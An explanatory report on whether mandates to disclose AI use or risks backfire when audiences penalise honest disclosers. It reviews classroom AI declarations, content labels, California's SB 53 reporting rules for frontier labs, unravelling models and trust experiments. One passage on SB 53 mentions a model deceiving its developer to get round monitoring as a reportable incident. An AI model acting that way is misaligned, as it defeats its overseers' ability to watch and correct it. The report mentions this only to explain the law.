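# Do disclosure mandates backfire when audiences punish honest disclosers?

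## What a disclosure mandate is and what it would mean for one to backfire

A disclosure mandate is a rule that requires someone to reveal a specified fact to the public, a client, an employer or a regulator. Lenders must state the cost of a loan, drug companies must warn of side effects, and food makers must list allergens. In the past few years, universities, scientific journals and governments have also begun requiring people to disclose whether they used artificial intelligence (AI) to produce a piece of work. Such rules usually exist because one party knows something the other needs to know and may prefer not to reveal it. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of research on these rules, gives the example of a doctor who knows better than the patient whether a treatment is appropriate and who may have private reasons to recommend it.

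Suppose two students use the same AI tool and hand in essays of equal quality. One declares the AI use, as the university requires, and the teacher marks that essay down. The other doesn't declare it and loses no marks. Something similar does happen. Jiahui Luo and Phillip Dawson, who study assessment in universities, interviewed 33 academics in China's Greater Bay Area about how they mark work when a student has declared AI use or when they suspect it. Some docked marks even where the rules allowed AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* (2025). One reasoned that if two assignments are equally good, a student who managed without AI is more capable and deserves a higher grade. Academics changed their minds when the interviewers pointed out that the guidelines permitted declared use.

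The student who declared will probably leave the declaration blank next time. If enough students do the same, the university will have a pile of blank declarations and teachers who know less than they think they do. This is a simple example of the worry about disclosure mandates, which extends well beyond classrooms.

### Labels, reports and frontier labs

A disclosure label is a short public notice attached to a work or product, such as "made with AI" or, on American food from genetically modified crops, "bioengineered". Many rules on AI-made content require one. Since June 2026, advertisers in New York have had to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer", a digital figure that looks like a real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Huamani's *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). The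 European Union's AI Act requires clear labels from 2 August 2026 on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

Other mandates require confidential reporting, in which the discloser informs only a regulator or neutral body that does not publish the discloser's name. Lawmakers have begun to apply this to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Labs made two relevant kinds of report in 2025 and 2026. An incident disclosure is a lab's report that its model or its security failed in a way that caused or could have caused harm. A capability disclosure is a lab's report that its model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks.

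*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires some disclosures to be public and keeps others confidential. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a new model, they must publish a summary of how they assessed it for catastrophic risk and what they found. A developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but California exempts that report from its public records law. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about these reports.

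The statute defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if death or bodily injury follows. When a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The same conduct inside a test would be a finding about capability instead.

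### Three links that must each hold

For a disclosure mandate to backfire by punishing the honest, audiences must penalize people who disclose, that penalty must lead people to conceal, and the overall result must be more harm than good. Evidence for one of these steps does not establish the next.

The penalty link holds if an audience lowers its trust, rating or demand because of the disclosure itself, with the work or product unchanged. That drop is the disclosure penalty. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, found one across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. But *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports no detectable penalty among software developers who were at ease with AI tools themselves and reviewed code with a note crediting an AI assistant. In a workplace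 like that, this first link fails, and a mandate does honest people little or no harm.

The concealment link holds only if people who have the fact to disclose, and a duty to disclose it, respond to the penalty by keeping silent. Blank forms alone do not establish this. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), which compares university AI policies with research, cites a UK business school where 74 per cent of students did not complete the mandatory AI declaration on their coursework. Some may have feared a lower mark, but others may have used no AI, overlooked the box or not known what counted as use. To show that the penalty causes the silence, a researcher has to vary the penalty and see whether disclosure changes, or at least ask people in confidence what they did and why.

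A mandate backfires only if it leaves its audience worse informed or worse protected than having no mandate would, and this net harm is the easiest part of the argument to take for granted. Without a mandate, most people would also have said nothing. Suppose 60 students in a class of 100 use AI. Without a rule, nobody declares it, and the teacher knows only that a majority probably used it. With a rule, 20 declare and 40 conceal. Concealment rises from zero to 40 because there was previously no rule to break. Yet a teacher who understands that some students conceal their AI use now knows about 20 essays for certain and can guess that half of the other 80 had AI help, which is a small improvement. A teacher who takes every blank form to mean that no AI was used is wrong about 40 students, and may well have been better off with a general suspicion. Whether the mandate backfires therefore depends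 heavily on how the audience interprets silence. The students who declared lose marks to classmates who hid their AI use, which is unfair, but that alone does not mean the mandate has backfired.

### Fair inference and stigma

A disclosure penalty can be justified. If goods made in a certain way break more often, a buyer who pays less after learning that a product was made that way is using the notice as lawmakers intended. Stigma is the part of the penalty that exceeds what the disclosed fact implies about quality or risk. In *Labeling Food Processes*, Messer, Costanigro and Kaiser (2017) find that labels about production methods can stigmatise conventionally produced food even where no scientific evidence shows harm or any difference in composition. They would reserve mandatory process labels for products that science has shown to damage health.

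The basic test for a disclosure penalty is to show people identical work with different disclosure statements. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, ran this test on AI systems that rate scientific papers. They took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and changed only the passage disclosing AI use, so any difference in ratings beyond the noise of repeated reviewing had to come from that passage. The six AI reviewers did not give significantly lower ratings when the statement disclosed AI help with writing, but all six gave lower ratings when it credited AI with the whole paper.

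This design measures the penalty but does not separate fair inference from stigma. A reader may reasonably use a disclosure statement to guess at things the page does not show, such as errors in the code behind an experiment. Leysen and colleagues reply that a doubtful reviewer should examine the code and data, and that docking points without doing so reflects a bias against certain uses of AI. That argument is persuasive where the audience can check, but weaker for a manager reading a cover letter to find out whether the applicant can write, since the letter is evidence of that only if the applicant wrote it.

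Luo and Dawson's rule, quoted in Times Higher Education, is that a teacher may mark students down for using AI if, and only if, it kept them from showing that they had met the outcomes the task assesses. Under that rule, a language student whose essay came from a chatbot can fairly lose marks, but a biology student who used AI to tidy the prose should not.

Comparing AI help with another kind of help can help show whether a penalty for disclosure reflects stigma or a fair inference about ability. In an experiment that GeekWire described, researchers at the organisation foundry10 showed people the same paragraph from a college essay and said that the student had help from ChatGPT, help from a human coach or no help. Readers rated the ChatGPT user as less competent and less likeable, but rated the coached student as average in competence. A coached student also does less alone, so a fair inference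 about ability should have lowered both students' competence ratings. The gap suggests stigma, or else a belief that ChatGPT does more of the work than a coach does.

### Mandates that fail in other ways

An older complaint about mandates is that nobody reads the notices. Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make it in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). A US mortgage borrower receives at least 50 forms at closing, which can total more than a hundred pages, and a regulator who perfects one form cannot reduce the number of others. If they are right about a given notice, the claim that audiences punish honest disclosers is wrong about it, because an unread notice brings no penalty and gives the discloser no reason to conceal anything. A bolder label may get more people to read a notice but also increase the penalty for honest disclosure.

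A notice can also produce too much trust. A patient may take a doctor's admission of a financial interest as proof of honesty and follow the advice more readily. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that the doctor may also feel that the admission gives them licence to pursue that interest. They raise the opposite danger as well, that a sick patient who learns of the conflict may avoid the doctor altogether. In that case the patient's overreaction causes the harm, even though everyone has been honest.

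A disclosure mandate can do net harm even when audiences do not punish disclosers and no one conceals anything, as the American law on sesame illustrates. Since January 2023 the FASTER Act has required food makers to declare sesame, to protect about 1.6 million people with the allergy. Makers face recalls if traces turn up in a product that does not list it. Some companies chose to add sesame and declare it, the Los Angeles Times (2022) reported before the law took effect. *Have a food allergy?*, from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), names five, including Chick-fil-A and Olive Garden, but adds that other makers cleaned up their production. Michigan Public (2023) reported that many people with the allergy find sesame harder to avoid than before. Their accounts are not a count of products, but if they are right, the law made labels more accurate and left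 the people who rely on them worse protected.

### What people do short of concealing

The most thorough lawful way to avoid a disclosure penalty is to give up the practice that must be disclosed. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that mandates often change the behavior of the people who disclose more than that of the people who read the disclosures, and they expect calorie labels to affect restaurants more than diners. Whether giving up the practice counts as success depends on the purpose of the rule. A rule on doctors' conflicts of interest succeeds if doctors turn down the payments, but a student who stops using a helpful tool that the university permits is worse off.

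Authors can reduce the risk of a bad reaction by disclosing in vague terms. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes sessions in which 11 participants sketched disclosure forms. Several preferred abstract terms because they worried about readers' reactions, and one would "keep it high level". *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) calls this strategic vagueness, in which authors can satisfy the requirement with phrases that have no precise boundary, such as "substantial AI assistance", and leave the interpretation open. Authors may also come to regard an early AI dialogue as scaffolding that their own revisions replaced, and leave it out. Leysen and colleagues found real statements that AI was used to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean polishing the prose or doing part of the research. All these authors comply, so compliance rates overstate how much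 readers learn.

Others leave the market. An advertiser can avoid New York, and a researcher can pick a journal without an AI rule. For a frontier lab, leaving can mean keeping a model in-house. California requires the public report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, so a lab that uses its model privately does not have to publish one. Large developers must still send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The sesame companies instead changed their products so that the unwelcome notice was true.

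### What the evidence can show, and how a label differs from a safety report

Economic models can show when disclosure benefits the discloser, given assumptions about what audiences believe and about the chance of exposure (someone else revealing the hidden fact). They can identify the conditions under which the chain holds, but not the size of any real penalty. Controlled experiments are well suited to testing the penalty link because researchers can hold the work fixed, but a participant's rating of a stranger does not show what the stranger will do next time. Market data record what people bought and what makers sold before and after a rule, which helps in assessing net harm, but prices and tastes also change for other reasons over the same period. Case records involve real disclosers with a lot to lose, but they omit any concealment that was never discovered. Loewenstein and colleagues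 note the objection that case studies are poor at revealing systematic patterns or separating cause from effect. There are so few frontier labs that case records make up most of the direct evidence about them.

Results about labels do not transfer easily to those labs. A label's readers are customers, viewers and teachers who give it a few seconds and can respond only by trusting, paying or grading less. A lab's safety report is read by regulators, security specialists, investors and rivals, some of whom can sue the lab or fix the same flaw in their own systems. The stakes differ as much, since a student's silence distorts a grade, while a lab's silence could hide a catastrophic risk, which California defines as the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

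Concealment is also easier to detect in some places than in others. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines a US master's programme that banned AI-written essays. Most applicants in 2025 sent at least one anyway, and admissions officers, who had the text in front of them, could often recognise such writing and rated it lower. When a model misbehaves on a lab's internal servers or an intruder copies its files, outsiders have nothing comparable to inspect, so exposure depends on employees, investigators or the intruder. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does. That gives a student or an advertiser a selfish reason to be honest, but the reason is weaker for a lab whose secret is unlikely to get out.

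## Economic models of when people disclose and when they hide

Fear of exposure is one selfish reason to be honest. Another, which applies even if nobody ever gets caught, is that an audience that hears nothing may assume the worst. If audiences always did so, honest disclosers would lose nothing to silent rivals, and lawmakers would have little need for mandates. Economists call this argument unravelling. A mandate can punish honest disclosers only where unravelling fails, and people hide for the same reasons that it fails.

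### Five sellers

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explained the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds anywhere from 0 to 100 apples, and the seller, who knows the number, may say nothing or be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this and gains nothing by holding back. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year.

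Suppose five people sell goods worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each can either prove the quality or stay silent. Buyers cannot tell the silent sellers apart, so they pay each of them the average value of the silent group. If all five stay silent, each gets 60. The sellers at 80 and 100 can do better by disclosing, and when they do, the average for the silent group falls. The table shows this process with free disclosure and with a disclosure cost of 15.

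| Sellers still silent | Price a silent seller gets | Who speaks if it is free | Who speaks if it costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 | 80 (keeps 65) and 100 (keeps 85) |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 (keeps 45) |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 | Nobody (40 would keep only 25) |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody has a reason to | Not reached |

When disclosure is free, only the seller with the worst good stays silent, so buyers know what that good is worth. When disclosure costs 15, the sellers whose goods are worth 20 and 40 both stay silent and sell at 30, so buyers overpay for the first good and underpay for the second.

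A cost of 15 also allows another stable outcome. If buyers believe from the start that only the worst seller would stay silent, they offer 20 for silence. The seller at 40 then prefers to disclose and keep 25, which confirms the buyers' belief. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) study models with several stable outcomes like these. They favour the one with the highest price for silence, here 30, assuming that silent sellers can offer buyers a rational interpretation of their silence. They also show that a disclosure cost need not produce any silence, contrary to a common belief. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, buyers offer so little for silence that even sellers with poor goods would rather pay to disclose.

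A disclosure penalty can have the same effect as the 15, but only to the extent that it is stigma. If buyers pay less because they have learned that a good is worse, that loss is already in the figures from 20 to 100. It does not stop the seller at 40 from disclosing, so unravelling continues. Stigma is an extra loss that falls only on sellers who disclose, as a fee would, and in this model it stops unravelling.

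### What unravelling needs

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure is costly, so a company's manager releases information only if it is better than some threshold, as Zhu (2015) summarises in *Discretionary Disclosure*. The cost might be the expense of verifying a claim, or the harm done when competitors, customers or regulators learn the information. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, the cost differs between companies and investors cannot see it, so they cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or a high cost. They fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that costs were high on average and varied a great deal. The forecasts included a lot of bad news, which a model with the same cost for every company would rule out.

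The audience must also know that the silent party has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back forecasts whose release would move the share price without changing what the company earns. One answer is that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast. Suppose there are ten sellers, two at each of the five qualities, and only one in each pair has had the goods appraised. The goods of the five sellers without an appraisal are worth 60 on average. If the informed sellers at 20 and 40 also stay silent, the seven silent sellers hold goods worth 360 in all, or about 51 each. Both informed sellers then get more than their goods are worth. Buyers cannot fairly assume that a silent seller has bad goods, because five of the seven have no appraisal to disclose.

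This gives people a reason not to find out. Matthias Dahm, Paula González and Nicolás Porteiro modelled an agency that looks for information companies have withheld and fines them for it. According to the Nottingham School of Economics' summary, stricter enforcement reduced selective reporting but also made companies less inclined to search for information. A company that must report every danger it finds in its product may test the product less.

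Claims must also be checkable. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist. Where a claim is hard to check, a seller can sometimes offer a warranty instead. A carmaker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, which a maker of bad cars could not afford to do. AI use is an awkward case because a student can credibly admit to using a chatbot but has no easy way to prove the more flattering claim that they did not. Non-users therefore cannot start the unravelling, and their blank forms look the same as those of users who hide. A mandate instead requires users to disclose, although they have the most to lose.

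Unravelling can also stop when speakers don't know which answer the audience would like, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018). A freelancer who doesn't know whether a client admires or despises AI skills may reasonably say nothing.

### Are audiences suspicious enough?

The remaining condition is psychological, and *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of it. A sender learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or send nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Revealing the number was free, senders could not lie, and receivers knew that every sender had a number, so the design removed all the obstacles described above. If receivers were fully suspicious, they would guess 1 whenever they got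 nothing, and every sender with a 2 or more would reveal it.

Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. They withheld more when they told the experimenters they expected lenient guesses, and their expectations were right on average, so hiding was a sensible response to the receivers they faced. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which audiences outside a laboratory seldom get. A teacher who accepts a blank AI declaration, for example, usually never learns whether it was true. A VoxEU article about the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means, which may do more good than a more prominent label.

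The game is abstract, and guessing a number doesn't evoke the feelings people have about machines or dishonesty. But unravelling failed here even without other obstacles, so it would be unwise to count on it where disclosure is costly and facts are hard to check.

### When hiding pays

A mandate adds two things to the seller's problem, a duty to speak and usually some punishment for silence. A simple rule captures the choice. Let D be the disclosure penalty, q the chance of exposure, T the trust lost on exposure and F the fine. Someone who cares only about the outcome discloses if

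D ≤ q × (T + F).

Suppose that a writer loses 20 points of trust by admitting AI use, and that a writer who hides it has a 30 per cent chance of exposure and would then lose 30 points. Schilke and Reimann's experiments also found a larger loss from exposure than from disclosure. With no fine, hiding loses 0.3 × 30 = 9 points on average, compared with a certain 20 for disclosing, so the writer hides. To make honesty the better choice, a fine on exposed hiders would have to be equivalent to losing about 37 points, since 0.3 × (30 + 37) is just over 20. Without a fine, the chance of exposure would have to rise to two thirds. The rule-maker could also try to reduce the loss from disclosure, since a loss of 9 points or less would make honesty worthwhile with no fine and no better detection.

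If exposure reduced trust no more than disclosure does, even certain exposure would give the writer no reason to disclose. The fine needed to induce disclosure rises quickly as exposure becomes less likely. At a 5 per cent chance of exposure it is 370 points, more than ten times the trust at stake. Such a fine may be more than a school or journal can impose, and a court might find it disproportionate to the offence.

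The rule leaves out conscience and assumes that people judge the odds correctly. It also treats D as fixed, but D is the gap between how an audience treats a declared work and how it treats one with a blank form, and enforcement can widen that gap. If readers come to believe that the mandate works, they may take a blank form as proof that the writer used no AI, so a writer who hides AI use successfully gains more. If this raises D from 20 to 25, the necessary fine rises from 37 to about 53.

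### How enforcement changes the value of silence

Several models of financial disclosure make this effect explicit. In *No news is good news* (2016), a company can be sued for withholding bad news, so investors take silence as a favourable sign. Companies with moderately good news then don't announce it. This reverses the usual unravelling, because companies now benefit from staying silent.

In *Enforcement and disclosure*, Franke and Simons (2023) model a rule that requires only companies worth less than a threshold to disclose. The further an offender's value falls below the threshold, the more likely it is to be caught. A company that is caught must publish its true value and pay a multiple of the amount by which investors had overvalued it. The worst companies comply, but those just below the threshold hide because they are unlikely to be caught. Suppose the detection intensity is 0.6,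 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and the penalty equals the overvaluation. Franke and Simons' formula for the dividing line then implies that only the lowest sixth of the range that must disclose complies. Raising the penalty by half brings compliance to a third of the range, while raising detection by half brings it to 44 per cent. Detection has more effect because it raises the chance of losing the inflated price as well as the chance of paying the penalty.

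As more bad companies comply, the companies that stay silent are better on average, so good companies have less reason to volunteer information. In the model, stronger enforcement therefore reduces the total number of companies that disclose, which could look like the mandate backfiring, even though prices end up closer to companies' true values.

Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that a seller may disclose less often when either the damages for silence or the chance of being caught increases. The working version, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015), sets out the mechanism. A seller caught hiding information must pay the buyer a multiple of the amount the buyer overpaid. Suppose the seller would receive 60 by staying silent and 40 by disclosing, the multiple is 2 and the chance of being caught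 is 30 per cent. The expected damages are 0.3 × 2 × 20 = 12, which is less than the 20 gained by hiding. With this multiple and chance of being caught, expected damages are always 60 per cent of the gain, so the seller hides whenever silence brings a higher price. Buyers know they may be compensated, so they pay more for goods about which the seller says nothing. Higher damages raise that price further, which leads more sellers to keep quiet.

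The result holds only if the chance of being caught times the multiple is below one and the money goes to the buyer. A fine paid to the state would not make silence more valuable in this way. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) answer Dye with a different way of settling claims, under which greater liability does encourage disclosure. They also warn against attributing all of a fall in share price to concealment, since the price could drift down even if managers had received no news to hide. So a fine can help, but lawmakers need to decide who receives it and how large it should be relative to the gain from hiding.

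### A platform, its creators and a fine

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI labels on platforms such as YouTube. Each creator makes one piece of content. A human-made piece has quality 1 and costs c to produce. An AI-made piece has quality v, which may be higher or lower than 1, and costs a fraction δ of c. Viewers value a piece labelled as AI at only a fraction f of its quality. That fraction varies between creators from 0 to 1, and is low for those whose audiences care most about authenticity. The platform keeps a share r of revenue and detects hidden AI use with probability β. A creator who is caught suffers a further loss of trust, a factor k, and a fine p. The three choices pay:

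- no AI: (1 − r) − c
- AI, hidden: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc
- AI, disclosed: (1 − r)fv − δc

Comparing the last two lines gives the hiding rule again. A creator who discloses is certain to lose part of the piece's value, while one who hides loses more, but only with probability β.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with a commission of 30 per cent, a human production cost of 0.5, a detection rate of 60 per cent and a trust factor of 0.8. If we also assume that AI halves the production cost and that its output is 20 per cent better than human work, the formulas imply that under a mandate with no fine, 28 per cent of creators avoid AI, 49 per cent hide their use of it and 23 per cent disclose it. Creators with sceptical audiences avoid AI, those with tolerant audiences disclose it, and those in between hide it.

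A fine of about 0.24, a quarter of the value of a human-made piece, stops creators from hiding their AI use. Slightly more than half of those who had hidden it give up AI, and the rest disclose it. The platform earns nearly 3 per cent more than it would without a mandate, when it labels only the AI work its detector catches. Creators as a group earn 17 per cent less. AI use falls from 77 to 46 per cent, and average quality drops from 1.15 to 1.09 because AI work is better than human work in this example.

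The platform gains from a mandate because creators may use AI to save money even when viewers will mark the work down, which reduces the platform's commission. The platform does not share those savings, and a mandate discourages such use. If AI saves little money, though, creators mostly use it where viewers like the result, so the platform has no reason to discourage it. If AI is almost free, most creators use it whatever the rule, and the mandate mainly leads viewers to mark down work that would otherwise have earned full value. When AI output is a fifth better than human work, a mandate is best for the platform if AI production costs between about 9 and 72 per cent as much as human production.

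For a similar reason, a mandate raises the platform's earnings only up to a certain level of AI quality. If AI work is 40 per cent better than human work and costs half as much to make, 11 per cent of creators still hide their AI use under the platform's best fine, and the platform would earn slightly more with no mandate. Above about 1.9 times human quality, the best fine under a mandate is zero. In Wu and colleagues' proof, the lower limit is the quality at which creators begin to use AI, so below it there is nothing to disclose. Their summary makes this limit sound more significant, saying that a mandate mainly suppresses adoption when AI is poor.

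### Testing the model's assumptions

Viewers in this model never suspect unlabelled work, so a hidden AI piece that escapes detection earns its full value however many creators are hiding. This assumption is the opposite of the one behind unravelling, and some evidence supports it. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), AI labels made people more receptive to false claims that carried unlabelled, human-made images. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research showing that unmarked items gain credibility when only some items carry a warning, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. However, a study that Wu and colleagues cite found no such boost for unlabelled misinformation. If viewers did grow suspicious, creators would gain less from hiding and the platform could set a smaller fine.

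The discount on labelled work is probably not fixed either. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) supports the idea that people discount labelled work, although *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages labelled as the work of an expert AI model persuaded people almost as well as unlabelled ones. According to the EEG study, an experiment by Gamage and colleagues found that describing an Airbnb profile as AI-written lowered trust only when people thought they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. A mandate changes the mixture people think they see, so it may also change the discount, but the model holds the discount constant when it compares a platform with a mandate to one without.

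Wu and colleagues assume that a human creator wrongly flagged as an AI user can always clear their name at no cost. They also note that the best detectors are often less than 80 per cent accurate and perform unevenly across languages. Creators who cannot easily win an appeal may be fined even though they did not use AI. This risk makes honest human work less attractive and weakens the case for raising fines.

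"Optimal" here means most profitable for the platform. Once AI is valuable enough, more accurate detection reduces the platform's profit under a mandate, so the platform, which sets the fine, may prefer a weak detector. Viewers' knowledge is measured separately, as the share of content that is human-made, labelled as AI or detected as AI. By that measure, a mandate always leaves viewers better informed, even where it makes content worse and creators poorer. But the measure ignores what viewers infer from a missing label, and that inference can decide whether a mandate backfires, as it did for the teacher reading blank declarations.

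## Experiments on how audiences judge people who disclose AI use

The economic models describe how people respond to an assumed disclosure penalty. Experiments measure the penalty by keeping the work the same and varying the disclosure. Researchers have done this with dismissal letters, poems, computer code, news stories and advertisements for family doctors. Most found a penalty, though its size varies considerably with the audience and the task, and in a few settings it disappears.

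### Trust in the discloser

Schilke and Reimann ran the broadest set of tests, published in 2025 as *The transparency dilemma*. Their 13 experiments covered communication, analysis and artistic work. Participants judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creatives and investment funds, and in every experiment they placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use. Ober (2025) reports three of the effects in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20 per cent less.

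Schilke and Reimann tested milder disclosures, some stating that AI had only proofread the text and others that a human had reviewed the output, but trust fell each time. It also fell when participants already knew that AI was involved.

Audiences penalized people who disclosed AI use whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Any credit they gave for volunteering the information, or leniency they showed toward people who were required to disclose it, was too small to remove the penalty. Lawmakers therefore cannot assume that a mandate will protect people who disclose from this penalty.

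Trust in people who used AI fell further when a third party exposed them, for instance after running their work through an AI detector, than when they admitted it themselves. An exposed user has to answer for both the AI use and the attempt to hide it. The experiments don't measure how likely exposure is, because the researchers decided whom to expose.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, meaning the sense that someone is behaving properly for their role. They argue that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, and that a disclosure draws attention to its absence. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examined this explanation in more detail. They first asked people to write about an acquaintance who had used ChatGPT in hiring. One respondent complained, "She's outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology."

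Ninety-four participants imagined working at a warehouse company and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, which makes it 15 per cent, or nearly half a standard deviation, lower with the disclosure. Participants who knew he had used ChatGPT also thought he was less committed and less authentic, and that his way of working was less typical.

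Schilke and Reimann argue that the impression of oddness comes first and leads to the doubts about commitment and sincerity. They concede that they measured these impressions without varying them, so the order remains a hypothesis. The choice of a dismissal letter also matters, because an employee may reasonably infer that a director who lets a chatbot write one cares less about his staff, even if the letter is no worse.

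### Laziness, competence and a price on disapproval

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll studied judgments of competence and motivation, rather than trust, in four experiments with 4,439 participants (each described in Dolan's 2025 article, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). In one, 1,215 people read about employees who got help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than employees in the other two groups. The employee's age, gender and job made no difference across 384 versions of the description. Readers in foundry10's college-essay experiment also judged AI help more harshly than human help.

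In another experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others played hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how the candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the non-user, while managers who used it often leaned towards the daily user. Both groups had the same facts and the same incentive, so their inferences cannot all have been fair.

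In the last experiment, 1,006 people assessed candidates for either a manual task, such as handwriting notes, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. People who did not use AI were more likely to see the AI users as lazy, and this hurt the candidates most when the task was manual. For the digital task, the penalty disappeared, and participants thought the AI users were a slightly better fit. Some of the apparent dislike of AI users may therefore be a judgement about whether the tool suits the job.

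Participants in these experiments learned about the AI use from the researchers' description, not from the employee. So they were penalizing the AI use itself, and disclosure matters because it is one way an audience finds out.

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would pay to act on their disapproval of AI use. Workers first counted emojis in five picture grids, earning a 20p bonus for each correct count. Some could click a button to see an AI model's answer, which the researchers had checked was correct. Next, 491 British adults received 40p each and could spend any of it on destroying workers' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, so 20p wiped out a full £1 bonus, and the spender gained nothing. The researchers told these adults how often some workers had actually clicked the button, but for others passed on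 only what the workers had reported.

| Counts done with AI, out of 5 | Bonus destroyed when the use was observed | Bonus destroyed when the worker reported the use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Workers who never had access to AI lost 9.8 per cent of their bonus on average, since some participants destroyed money for no evident reason. Participants varied widely in how much they destroyed. When a worker had used AI for everything, the median participant paid 4p to destroy 20 per cent of the bonus.

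The experiment included only workers who got all five counts right, so the AI users delivered the same results as everyone else. Concerns about quality therefore cannot explain why they lost more money. The penalty was close to pure stigma, although the people who imposed it might have considered it fair because the AI users earned the same money for less work.

The first row of the table also shows that people distrust a worker's own claim not to have used AI. Workers whom the researchers had observed working without AI lost 9.7 per cent, and those who only reported working without it lost 11.5 per cent. Niszczota and Grützner attribute the gap to suspicion, because someone who cannot check a denial may take it for a lie. The gap is small. It is statistically significant when they compare reported with observed use, but workers who denied using AI did not lose significantly more than those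 who never had the option.

The gap between the top and bottom of the last column matters more for disclosure mandates. A worker who admitted using AI throughout lost about 32p of the £1 bonus, while one who claimed not to have used it lost between 11p and 12p. The audience was suspicious, but not nearly enough to make lying unprofitable, much as receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's number game trusted silence too much. Workers in the experiment had to report something, but Niszczota and Grützner point out that someone hiding AI use outside the laboratory would more likely say nothing, which may attract less suspicion than a flat denial.

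### Sixteen attempts to shift the penalty for creative writing

Employers may care about effort because they pay for it, but people reading a poem they haven't paid for also rate it lower when they believe AI was involved. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants were told that either an AI model or a person had written a poem or story, then read it. In most cases, ChatGPT had written it. Believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. That is about a third of the losses in trust that Ober lists. The scales differ, but people may also find it harder to think badly of a story they have just read than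 of a stranger.

In most of the 16 experiments, the researchers tried to shrink the penalty. They varied whether the writing was in first or third person, whether it was poetry or prose, and whether its subject was sad or cheerful. They replaced the human characters with animals, aliens and robots, in case readers minded AI use less when the story was not about people. They asked some readers to judge coherence instead of artistry. They had others first read an article about the impressive emotional or cognitive abilities of AI, and in several experiments they gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture.

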